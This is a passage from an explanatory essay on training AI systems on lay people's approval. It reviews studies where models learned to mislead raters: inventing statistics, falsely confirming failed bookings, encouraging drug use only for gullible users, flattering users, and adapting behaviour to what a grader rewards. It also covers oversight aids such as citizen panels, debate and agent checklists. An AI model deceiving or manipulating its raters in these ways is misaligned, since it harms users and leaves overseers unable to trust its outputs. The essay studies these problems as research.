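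So voters don't seem to ruin public budgets, which counts against the critics, but a good training signal has to do more than avoid ruinous choices.

### Medical and legal advice

Individual answers are easier to check than laws. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a health website and had GPT-3, an early large language model, answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each AI answer, and the researchers sorted these answers into high and low accuracy. They then showed 96 lay people a random selection of the doctors' and AI answers, without saying who had written them, and asked whether each was valid, yes or no.

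| Source of the answer | Share of lay raters who called it valid |
|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% |
| Doctor | 81% |

The false approval rate was therefore 87%, almost the same as the rate for the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with professional testers. A reward model fitted to these votes would give the inaccurate AI answers a score of about 1.90 and the doctors' answers 1.45, although the difference could be due to chance.

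Raters found even the inaccurate AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers, scoring them 4.48 out of 5 compared with 3.97. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said that it wouldn't, and that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. The AI answered in one smooth sentence that surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to.

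The physicians' labels may not be fully reliable, however. An answer counted as low accuracy if one physician said "yes" and three said "maybe", so some of these answers may have been vague rather than wrong. The physicians also knew that they were judging AI. When six other physicians rated the same answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Some of the lay raters' 87% may therefore have been reasonable. GPT-3 is also old, and newer models make fewer errors, but that doesn't make raters better at spotting the errors that remain.

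Lay people also liked AI legal advice. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed British participants answers to 18 legal problems, half written by lawyers and half by ChatGPT. Participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on the lawyers' (7.23 against 6.74 on a nine-point scale), and a second experiment gave a similar result. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers named the source. Length can't explain the preference this time, because the lawyers' answers were longer. ChatGPT's answers were harder to read, according to a standard formula, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality.

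Nobody checked whether the preferred advice was any worse, so this experiment can't show that the participants chose badly. It does show how little a preference reveals about the quality of advice. In one problem, a council had refused permission for a metal fence. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits needs no permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is protected in some way. Someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence she was entitled to build, and she would have no reason to be dissatisfied with the advice.

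### Research ideas before and after anyone tries them

Unlike a medical answer, a water plan cannot be fully checked until the reservoir is built. The best evidence on how well people judge proposals before they are carried out comes from AI research, though the judges there were experts. In an earlier study, specialists rated research ideas from human researchers and from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they scored the AI ideas higher. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a short paper. Other specialists rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

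| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. They ended slightly below the human ideas, but with 24 AI projects and 19 human ones, that difference could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain why the AI ideas' scores fell so much further than the human ideas' scores.

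Reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, they tended to assume that a method would work and ask how interesting that would be, though one admitted that an outcome was "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards they could see whether it had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing needs that they could have foreseen. Reviewers had also given some AI ideas credit for plans that were never carried out. One idea was to have native speakers of several languages judge the results, which a reviewer had praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who ran the project used an AI judge instead to save time and money. This happened with six AI ideas and no human ones, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusion.

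The study covered only ideas for new ways of prompting language models, and today's models are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gap may well be smaller now. The judges' difficulty doesn't depend on the model in the same way. For most measures, an idea's score before the experiment was only weakly related to its score afterwards.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked experts which of two published research ideas had performed better on standard tests, a measure that involves no reviewers. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, no better than a coin toss. With so few pairs, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 64%.

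The experts sided with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people voting by coin toss. A developer could therefore easily read too much into three-quarters of raters agreeing about a plan.

AI models did better after training on past results. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 earlier pairs picked the winner in 64.4% of the experts' pairs and 77% of a larger set, while models of the time without this training did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1% for a much smaller model trained in a similar way. Both models learned from results rather than from people's approval. A developer wouldn't have thousands of finished reservoirs to train on, but could use a similar method for parts of a water plan with a long record, such as leak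 repairs.

### What good verdicts have in common

Lay people seem to judge best when they can see the result. School buyers paid for stadiums and not for ventilation. A child spared a cavity by fluoride never learns of it, and most residents never find out how fast the fire engine would have come. The closest to a controlled test is the comparison of research ideas judged with and without results, but the judges were specialists, not lay people. No study here varied only how visible the result was. Visibility can also distort a verdict by drawing approval towards whatever people can see, as it did with the stadiums.

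Personal experience should also help, though probably more when cause and effect are close together. Parents know whether a classroom is cold, while the medical raters were only imagining themselves as patients. But people in Grand Rapids blamed their symptoms on fluoride that wasn't in their water. The evidence for this distinction is only a few examples and common sense.

The case for repeating votes is weaker. Portland rejected fluoridation in 1956, 1962, 1980 and 2013. Its residents never had fluoridated water at home in between, so voting again taught them nothing about what fluoridation would do. Even prompt feedback may not be enough, since the football fans who bet on favourites saw scores every week and their bias still grew. Repeated votes do clearly give a district that wrongly rejected a school bond another chance to pass it.

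Lay verdicts have the best record on questions of value, partly because of how people measure that record. If the question is how much residents are willing to pay to avoid water rationing, the right answer is whatever they want once they understand the choice. Matsusaka's evidence that votes bring policy closer to opinion is strongest for questions of this kind. But most proposals mix values with facts. A resident who votes for a reservoir is saying both that a secure supply is worth the higher charges and that the reservoir will provide one, and her vote counts equally for both judgments.

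## What happens when a system is trained to win lay approval?

Sponsors of the fluoride and school-bond measures had few chances to revise a proposal after a defeat, while an AI system in training revises its proposals thousands of times and keeps whatever raises its score. Researchers have used this process to teach AI systems things that nobody knew how to program. It has also made some systems better at convincing the people who check their answers that wrong ones are right.

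### Judging a backflip

The best-known early demonstration is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and video games. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and watched pairs of video clips lasting 1 to 2 seconds. They picked the better clip in each pair, usually within 3 to 5 seconds. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the robot trained on the model's scores.

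With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well on eight robotics tasks as robots trained on the tasks' true scores. Contractors judged six of the tasks and a researcher judged the other two. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the system improved at most of them, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

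Christiano and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips by comparing 900 pairs of video clips, which took less than an hour. They made the comparisons themselves, so this isn't direct evidence about lay raters, but almost anyone could have done the same. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded backflips, and the robot trained on it flipped much less elegantly.

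Researchers train systems on lay approval in the hope that judging is easier than doing. A person who can't do a backflip, or program a robot to do one, can still recognise one. Judging is easier when the judge can see everything that matters and failure looks different from success.

But in the same project, a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The evaluators couldn't judge depth from the video, so a larger group would have made the same mistake. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

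Better video can't reveal everything, though. The standard versions of the robotics tasks penalise a robot for using too much force at its joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a clip can't see force, so their results only cover the visible parts of each task. Similarly, a resident reading the water plan can check whether it would raise her bill but not whether the rock under the reservoir leaks, and the plan may read the same either way.

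### What selection by approval rewards

Suppose a plan's approval is the sum of its quality and its appeal. Appeal is anything that wins votes without making the plan better, such as a flattering title or an irrelevant citation. Quality and appeal vary independently across plans, each with a standard deviation of 1. An AI system writes 1,000 plans, and the developer keeps the one with the highest approval.

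If quality and appeal are normally distributed, the highest of 1,000 approval scores is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Approval has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning plan's approval is about 4.6 above average, with quality and appeal contributing 2.3 each. A developer who could choose directly by quality would have gained 3.2 in quality.

More generally, if quality has a standard deviation of q and appeal has a standard deviation of a, the winner's quality exceeds the average by

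3.24 × q² / √(q² + a²)

The formula for the gain in appeal is the same, except that the numerator is a². The table gives three cases. In the third, more appealing plans tend to be worse, perhaps because they leave out costly maintenance.

| | Gain in quality | Gain in appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and appeal vary equally | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Appeal varies three times as much | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Appeal varies three times as much and has a correlation of −0.5 with quality | −0.6 | 9.2 |

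Choosing by approval can therefore select a better-than-average plan even when approval mostly measures appeal, though appeal improves far more than quality. Quality falls only if more appealing plans tend to be worse. If appeal varies three times as much as quality, quality falls once the correlation between them drops below −1/3. If they vary equally, quality can't fall.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. If the score is exactly this approval, training with a penalty of β raises average quality by q²/β and average appeal by a²/β. A smaller β increases both gains, but when appeal varies three times as much as quality (a = 3q), appeal gains nine times as much at any β.

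A rare trick can reduce the gain in quality more than these smooth distributions suggest. Suppose quality and appeal vary equally, but one plan in a hundred also contains a trick, like the robot's hand in front of the camera, that adds 20 to its approval and is unrelated to its quality. About ten of the 1,000 plans will contain the trick, and one of those ten will win. The developer is in effect choosing the best of ten, so the gain in quality drops from 2.3 to about 1.1.

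### Wrong answers that look right

Experiments can test how much more appealing a system can become without getting better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran one in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with human judges and two tasks with known right answers.

In the reading task, a language model read a passage averaging about 3,800 words, chose between two possible answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had already established which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of about 34 tests.

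For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, a freelancing site. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. For each task, raters judged the model's work on 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which version had produced it.

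The researchers trained the reading model with one of two reward models. One was fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other to votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots' answers. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because they had noticed that raters mostly tried a few simple inputs.

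| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | False approval rate before | False approval rate after | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

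Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false approval rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they show that training made wrong answers more convincing. In the first case, raters judging the trained model made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random.

Raters used their full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the case, so a few gullible people don't explain it either. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, its answers improved, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was the training signal, not the training method.

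The raters' comments help explain how the trained model misled them. The model invented evidence both before and after it was trained to win approval, but the earlier version's inventions were sometimes nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other. The trained version was more consistent. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. Its programs were also harder to read, so raters relied on running a few tests, which the faulty programs often passed. A developer who checked some answers by hand could be misled in the same way.

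The experiment allowed only three minutes for a passage that takes most people about 15 minutes to read, and it didn't test other limits. More time would probably have helped. But residents who get a short summary of a long water plan aren't much better off than the participants were, and few would earn anything for being right.

### Would a majority vote have caught the errors?

Each rater in this experiment judged alone, and the researchers didn't combine their verdicts. The raters weren't a random sample of the public, and most were probably better readers than average. To see what pooling could do, suppose that 101 people had voted on each wrong answer, and that every wrong answer had the same chance of misleading each voter, independently of the other voters.

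| Task and training signal | One rater approves, before | One rater approves, after | Majority of 101 approves, before | Majority of 101 approves, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 3% | 99.9% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 25% | Over 99.9% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | Under 0.1% | 34% |

Before training, the majority would have rejected most of the wrong answers. After training, it would have approved nearly all the wrong answers on the reading task, because training pushed the average rater's false approval rate above 50%. A developer who tested the crowd on the untrained model would have had good reason to trust the majority, but would have been badly misled once the model was trained.

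Some wrong answers mislead more people than others. If 65% of the wrong answers had fooled every rater and the rest had fooled none, a majority vote would have approved 65% of them, the same as a single rater. If 30% had fooled every rater and the rest had each fooled slightly less than half, a majority vote would have approved only 30%. The published averages are compatible with any of these cases. Invented statistics tend to mislead many raters in the same way, so a large crowd probably would not have removed the problem, but only an experiment with many raters per answer could settle the question.

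### Satisfied shoppers with the wrong television

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with human raters and a current model. Two years later, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) still describes it as the closest earlier result to its own. The models in the experiment had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's. A current model would get most of these questions right, leaving raters fewer errors to miss. But it might argue more convincingly for its remaining wrong answers, since AI systems can now out-persuade debate champions. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

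The closest thing to a replication used an AI model in place of the raters. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. Only the chatbot could see a table of each product's features. A shopper scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the feature she needed, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

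When shoppers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training steadily raised their satisfaction but lowered their actual benefit until, on average, they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a shopper wanted a screen with 8K resolution, and the trained chatbot falsely told her that two of the three products had it. This is the case in the last row of the table on selection, where greater appeal means lower quality.

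Liang and colleagues then had each shopper rate the chatbot only after a separate simulation had shown her what she ended up with. Satisfaction and actual benefit now rose together, because a false promise no longer improved the rating. The chatbot trained this way also did better in an online study with human participants.

A developer could try the same with the water plan by showing residents a simulated drought before they vote. Someone other than the system that proposed the plan would have to supply the simulation, as with the plan's summary.

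### Finding the users who can be manipulated

A system can also gain approval by treating people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the chatbot badly if it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, it was telling them the booking had gone through.

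In another setting, users said they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In one version, 98% of them rewarded sensible advice and 2% rewarded encouragement to go ahead. The trained model encouraged the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell the 2% apart by details of their background, and it still treated them differently when the researchers stopped telling it that these users were gullible.

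Average approval would hardly reveal this behaviour. If encouragement led all of the 2% to give positive ratings instead of negative ones, overall approval would rise by only two percentage points. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect it, because the model behaved normally with most people.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot began discouraging users from travelling, for example by questioning whether the weather was good enough.

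The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how many real people would. It does show that if a small group of users rewards bad behaviour, a model can learn to find that group during training.

Hired annotators are harder to exploit individually because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. Residents who all read the same published summary are similarly protected, since the AI system has to use wording that works on the whole city. They would lose that protection if a chatbot explained the plan to each of them separately and then collected their votes.

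### Hearts, thumbs and polite thanks

Meta's experiment with heart reactions shows that training on real users' approval can make a system behave worse without any deception. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because users often leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. Training therefore taught the chatbot to end conversations. It asked roughly half as many follow-up questions and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye again and again.

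Meta also gave up much helpfulness for few extra hearts. At the highest weight, the 28% increase was about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, while the helpfulness score fell by 16%. At a third of that weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. The reward model for hearts distinguished poorly between factual and false answers, so raising the weight further would have done little to improve accuracy.

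OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached many more people. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before OpenAI released the model, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify flattery as the problem, and no test before release measured flattery. OpenAI sided with the users and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

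The trial users may well have been right about what they liked. But a user who hears that her business idea is brilliant can't tell from one conversation that the chatbot praises nearly every idea. An expert who has tried many versions of the model is more likely to notice. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over problems like this even when user trials go well.

The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it wasn't a clean test of training on approval. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. It thought that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably added to the shift.

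A system can also go wrong when it treats users' politeness as approval. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested very small language models that worked for simulated users by day and learned from their reactions each night. A separate model read the reactions and chose which of the day's attempts to learn from. On a shopping task, models that learned from true outcomes improved from 13 points out of 100 to about 62. But in three of five runs with one version of the separate model, the score fell to 3 or less after one night. That version had mistaken a few polite farewells for success, as when a shopper thanked the model for trying and left with nothing.

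A stricter reader, which ignored vague or merely polite reactions, kept four of five models near 60 points for two weeks. By day 60, though, these models had fallen to between 9 and 22 points. Kongsilp couldn't say why. The models had only about two examples a day to learn from, but that may be only part of the reason.

Another of his experiments is closer to the water plan, because the users couldn't see the result. Simulated customers asked for changes to bookings and orders but had no access to the company's database. They often thanked the model sincerely after it had failed, and 80% of the conversations it learned from were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. The customers' thanks caused only some of this fall, since the rate still fell, to 13%, when the model learned only from real successes. The harm from thanks was clearest on airline tasks,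 where models that learned from real successes ended with a 35% success rate, compared with 2% for those that learned from thanks.

Reading the reactions more carefully can't fix this, because the customers meant what they said. Residents who thank the city for a new reservoir after three wet years would mean it too.

### A fixed judge falls behind

Meta kept refitting its reward models as its chatbots changed. Christiano and colleagues had found years earlier that a reward model fitted only to judgments from the start of training could teach a system to behave badly. In the video game Pong, it sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

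*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this decline for a system that proposed changes to how researchers train other language models. A second AI model acted as the judge, using the results of 100 real experiments to predict how much each change would help. The researchers then carried out some of the proposals to check the judge's predictions.

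Early in training, the judge identified the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end it was right only 37% of the time, although the judge hadn't changed. Training had led the system towards ideas that the judge overrated. For instance, the judge wrongly predicted that one change would improve a model called NanoChat, and the share of NanoChat proposals that used it rose from 30% to 79%.

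In a second version, the researchers paused training several times, tested the proposals that the judge rated highest, and gave the judge the results. The judge's accuracy was still 61% at the end, and the share of NanoChat proposals with the harmful change fell to 8%. When the researchers tested the highest-rated proposals instead of a random selection, the final system's proposals produced about 57% more improvement on average.

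A developer could likewise ask residents to vote on the plans that the reward model rates highest. The votes would correct the reward model's mistakes about what residents approve of, but not the residents' mistakes about reservoirs. Engineers would have to examine the most popular plans to correct those.

Ballot campaigns adapt to voters far more slowly. Lin and colleagues estimate that a typical training run of this kind must score 25,600 proposals. At the 2026 rate of 146 statewide measures per two-year cycle, American voters would need about 350 years to decide that many. A sponsor who polled a new draft every week would still need almost 500 years. A sponsor therefore has few chances to accidentally discover a wording that exploits a weakness in voters' judgment, and opponents have time to respond to each attempt.

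### Working out what the judge wants

The systems described so far may have only picked up particular habits that earned approval, such as saying goodbye. A capable system could learn a more general strategy of working out what its judge will reward and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking system behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the judge rewards the right thing.

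Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by training two copies of the same model on invented documents that gave different accounts of its judge. In one copy's documents, an automated grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The researchers swapped these preferences for the other copy. Both copies then worked on programming tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

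| Version of the model | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

The models came from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Over that run, the gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later model behaved very honestly when it believed honesty would earn a reward, so a test that rewarded honesty would have made it look safer than the earlier one.

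Training a model to cheat can strengthen its tendency to do what its grader favours. When Højmark and colleagues changed the beliefs of the open model gpt-oss-120b about its grader, its behaviour shifted towards what the grader favoured by an average of 33 percentage points. The shift was 86 points for a version that had learned to cheat on programming tests.

None of these graders were lay raters, and a released model would normally also have had safety training. But a system trained on residents' votes could develop the same tendency. It would then write accurate drought figures if the information it had indicated that residents would check them, and might exaggerate the figures if it indicated that they wouldn't. More votes wouldn't reveal this, because residents who don't check the figures would approve both plans. To test for it, a developer could adapt the experiment by training one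 copy of the system on documents about residents who check drought figures and another on documents about residents who don't, then comparing the figures in their plans.

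## Can explanations, debate or deliberation make lay verdicts better?

Residents who could check the water plan's drought figures would be harder to mislead, but few of them have the time or training. They could instead get help from a group of fellow citizens who study the plan, two AI systems that argue opposite sides, or an AI assistant that looks up evidence. Whether this makes their votes more accurate depends largely on the helper's knowledge and on who controls the helper.

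### A panel of citizens in Oregon

In 2010 Oregon began asking small groups of voters to study ballot measures and write a page about each one for other voters. *What is the Citizens Initiative Review Commission?* (Puthenpurayil, 2017) describes this process, the Citizens' Initiative Review. Organisers drew 20 to 25 voters at random, matched the group to the state's population by age, race, party and other traits, and paid them roughly the average daily wage. The panelists questioned campaigners from both sides and independent experts for four days (originally five), then wrote a page together and voted on its contents. The state printed the page in the official pamphlet that it mails to every registered voter.

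The rules make it hard for anyone with a stake in the result to control the panel. According to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission*, both sides get equal time unless most panelists decide otherwise, and campaigners who testified may comment on the draft arguments. Six of the 11 commissioners who oversee the reviews are former panelists. The commission can't accept money from companies, unions or political action committees.

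The page is in effect a cue designed to deserve trust. A cue helps voters when its source knows the subject and shares their interests. In 2008, some Californians knew Governor Schwarzenegger's position on four gambling measures and thought he represented people like them. *Shortcuts to Deliberation?* (Binder, Boudreau and Kousser, 2011) reports that these voters were 10 percentage points more likely to vote in line with their own preferences. A randomly chosen panel could similarly help voters who don't trust any politician.

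*Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* (Gastil, 2014) describes the first test. Measure 73 proposed longer minimum sentences for certain sex crimes and drunk driving, and nearly three-quarters of Oregonians favoured it before the panel reviewed it. Crime victims testified on both sides, and the panelists came to doubt the supporters' evidence and recommended a no vote. Researchers then surveyed 431 people who had neither voted nor read the pamphlet. About two-thirds of those who read nothing, a neutral letter or the official summary planned to vote yes, compared with 40.5% of those who read the panel's page.

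Some of those readers may have followed the panel's advice without learning much. Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, pooled experiments on 13 reviews in five states, in which 10,872 voters answered true-or-false questions about the measures. Measure 73 was the only one where reading the page didn't improve their answers. But the *Evaluation of the 2010 Citizens' Initiative Review* found that readers did learn about that measure. The page may also have changed which facts people thought important, which a quiz wouldn't detect.

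Readers did learn something about the other 12 measures. Across all 13, the share of correct answers rose from 44% to between 54% and 60% (the paper's figures for the gain don't quite agree). Wrong answers fell by about 8 points, and Democrats and Republicans gained about equally. In a smaller set of reviews, people who read only the panel's page gave correct answers 50% of the time, compared with 44% for those who read only the official guide.

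These experiments didn't test whether votes served people's aims better, or whether the resulting policies worked. Gastil thinks it's obvious that better-informed citizens choose better, but he isn't a neutral judge, since he had proposed such panels in 2000. The San Diego study of Proposition 7 found no clear sign that voters who knew the facts were better at turning their preferences into votes.

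A panel can also give voters more than a recommendation. In 2012 a panel backed a corporate tax measure by 19 votes to 5, but it began its page by warning that the money might not increase school funding as promised, because legislators could move other money out of schools. An AI developer who recorded only the panel's yes would lose that warning.

### Who read the page, and what became of it

*The Citizens' Initiative Review*, a slide presentation, reports that 29% of Oregon voters read at least one panel's page in 2010, 43% in 2012 and 44% in 2014. These figures are rough, because the 2010 survey reached only 68 people who had completed their ballots and response rates were between 3% and 9%. People who answer election surveys probably read more about ballot measures than most.

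Even a page that few people read can affect the result. If 29% of voters read it and their support fell by 26 points, as in the experiment, support across the state would drop by about 7.5 points. This roughly fits the result for Measure 73. About two-thirds of the people who hadn't read the page supported the measure, and it passed with 57%. The rest of the campaign could also explain the drop.

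Oregon never gave the reviews stable funding. A 2011 law made them permanent, but legislators provided no money, so the organisers relied on private donors. Shortening the panels to four days saved some money. Puthenpurayil, who compiled his account while studying with the nonprofit that designed the process, adds that well-funded interest groups were unenthusiastic because the reviews undermined their advertising.

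Oregon held no review in 2018, according to Gastil's *Thoughts on the CIR From Afar*. A 2019 bill would have created an endowment but didn't identify where the money would come from, according to Kim To's *Fiscal Impact of Proposed Legislation* (2019). The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 250 — Initiative and Referendum* still lists the commission, but the Legislative Fiscal Office's *Review of Semi-Independent Agency Reports (2024)* (2025) describes it as nonoperational since the 2015–17 budget period for lack of funding. Other states have also tried the process, as have Finland and Switzerland.

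### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

A city could instead have two AI systems argue for and against the water plan. If one misstated the drought record, the other could win by pointing it out, so a resident might spot a false claim she couldn't have checked herself.

The best-known test is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024). Two AI models read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges saw only the arguments and the debaters' quotations, which software checked against the story.

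| Judge | Correct without a debate | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 76% |

The 28-point gain is large, but the judges started with almost no information. Someone who sees only a question and two possible answers can do little better than guess, so any accurate quotation is likely to help. The gain therefore doesn't show how much a debate would help a resident who can already read the plan.

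Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. But when Wen and colleagues trained a single model to win over raters, the raters became less accurate, because the model had no opponent to expose its invented evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote the passage that proves a claim wrong.

Other results are weaker. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, conclude from earlier experiments that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Debate can fail even then, as in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), where Parrish and colleagues had people who knew a text write arguments for right and wrong answers. Judges who hadn't read the full text did no better with these arguments, but they improved when they saw short extracts from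 the text. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate helped when the judge couldn't see the text, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge and the debaters had the same information.

A more recent experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), used claims about COVID-19 that people argue about in real life. People judged the claims more accurately after two AI advisers argued opposite sides than after talking to a single adviser. But this is a weak comparison when the single adviser is defending a false claim.

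Debate also has a theoretical weakness. Suppose one system gives a 500-step geological argument that the reservoir is safe, and one step is wrong. Its opponent may conclude that the reservoir is unsafe but need an enormous amount of computing to find the wrong step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes debate rules to address this and proves that an honest debater can win under them with about as much computing as its opponent. The proof assumes that the answer isn't too sensitive to small errors in the steps, and it doesn't cover how a tired resident would judge the debate.

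For the water plan, debate would probably work best on questions that a document can settle, such as whether the hydrology report supports the drought figures. It would help less with deciding whether a secure supply is worth higher charges. The developer would also control both debaters. If it trained them to win residents' votes, both might learn to use flattering language and irrelevant citations. Debate also couldn't reveal a fault that both debaters had missed.

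### A clearer view of what an agent did

An explanation from the AI system takes fewer resources than a debate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, researchers from Microsoft and the University of Washington tested ways of showing people how an AI agent had reached an answer. The participants, 12 in each of three studies, all worked for a large technology company, so they probably understood agents better than most lay raters would.

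In the first study, participants used the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps with screenshots and summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one, and only half of those participants noticed.

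The researchers then tried shorter displays of finished tasks. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong. With a checklist of what a correct answer required and the assumptions the agent had made, they recognized 65%. The two displays covered different tasks, so some of this gap may be due to differences in difficulty. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

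The final study added the checklist to the full record, with links to the relevant screenshots.

| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy is two more correct verdicts out of 48, which could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is more worrying, though it also comes from few people. Participants could also use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the new display's benefit.

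The researchers wrote the checklist by hand for the experiment, but it partly relied on the agent's own account. If the agent had wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the researchers marked the requirement as met. They suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. A checklist for the water plan would have the same problem if the system that wrote the plan also decided which requirements the plan met.

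### AI help for human raters

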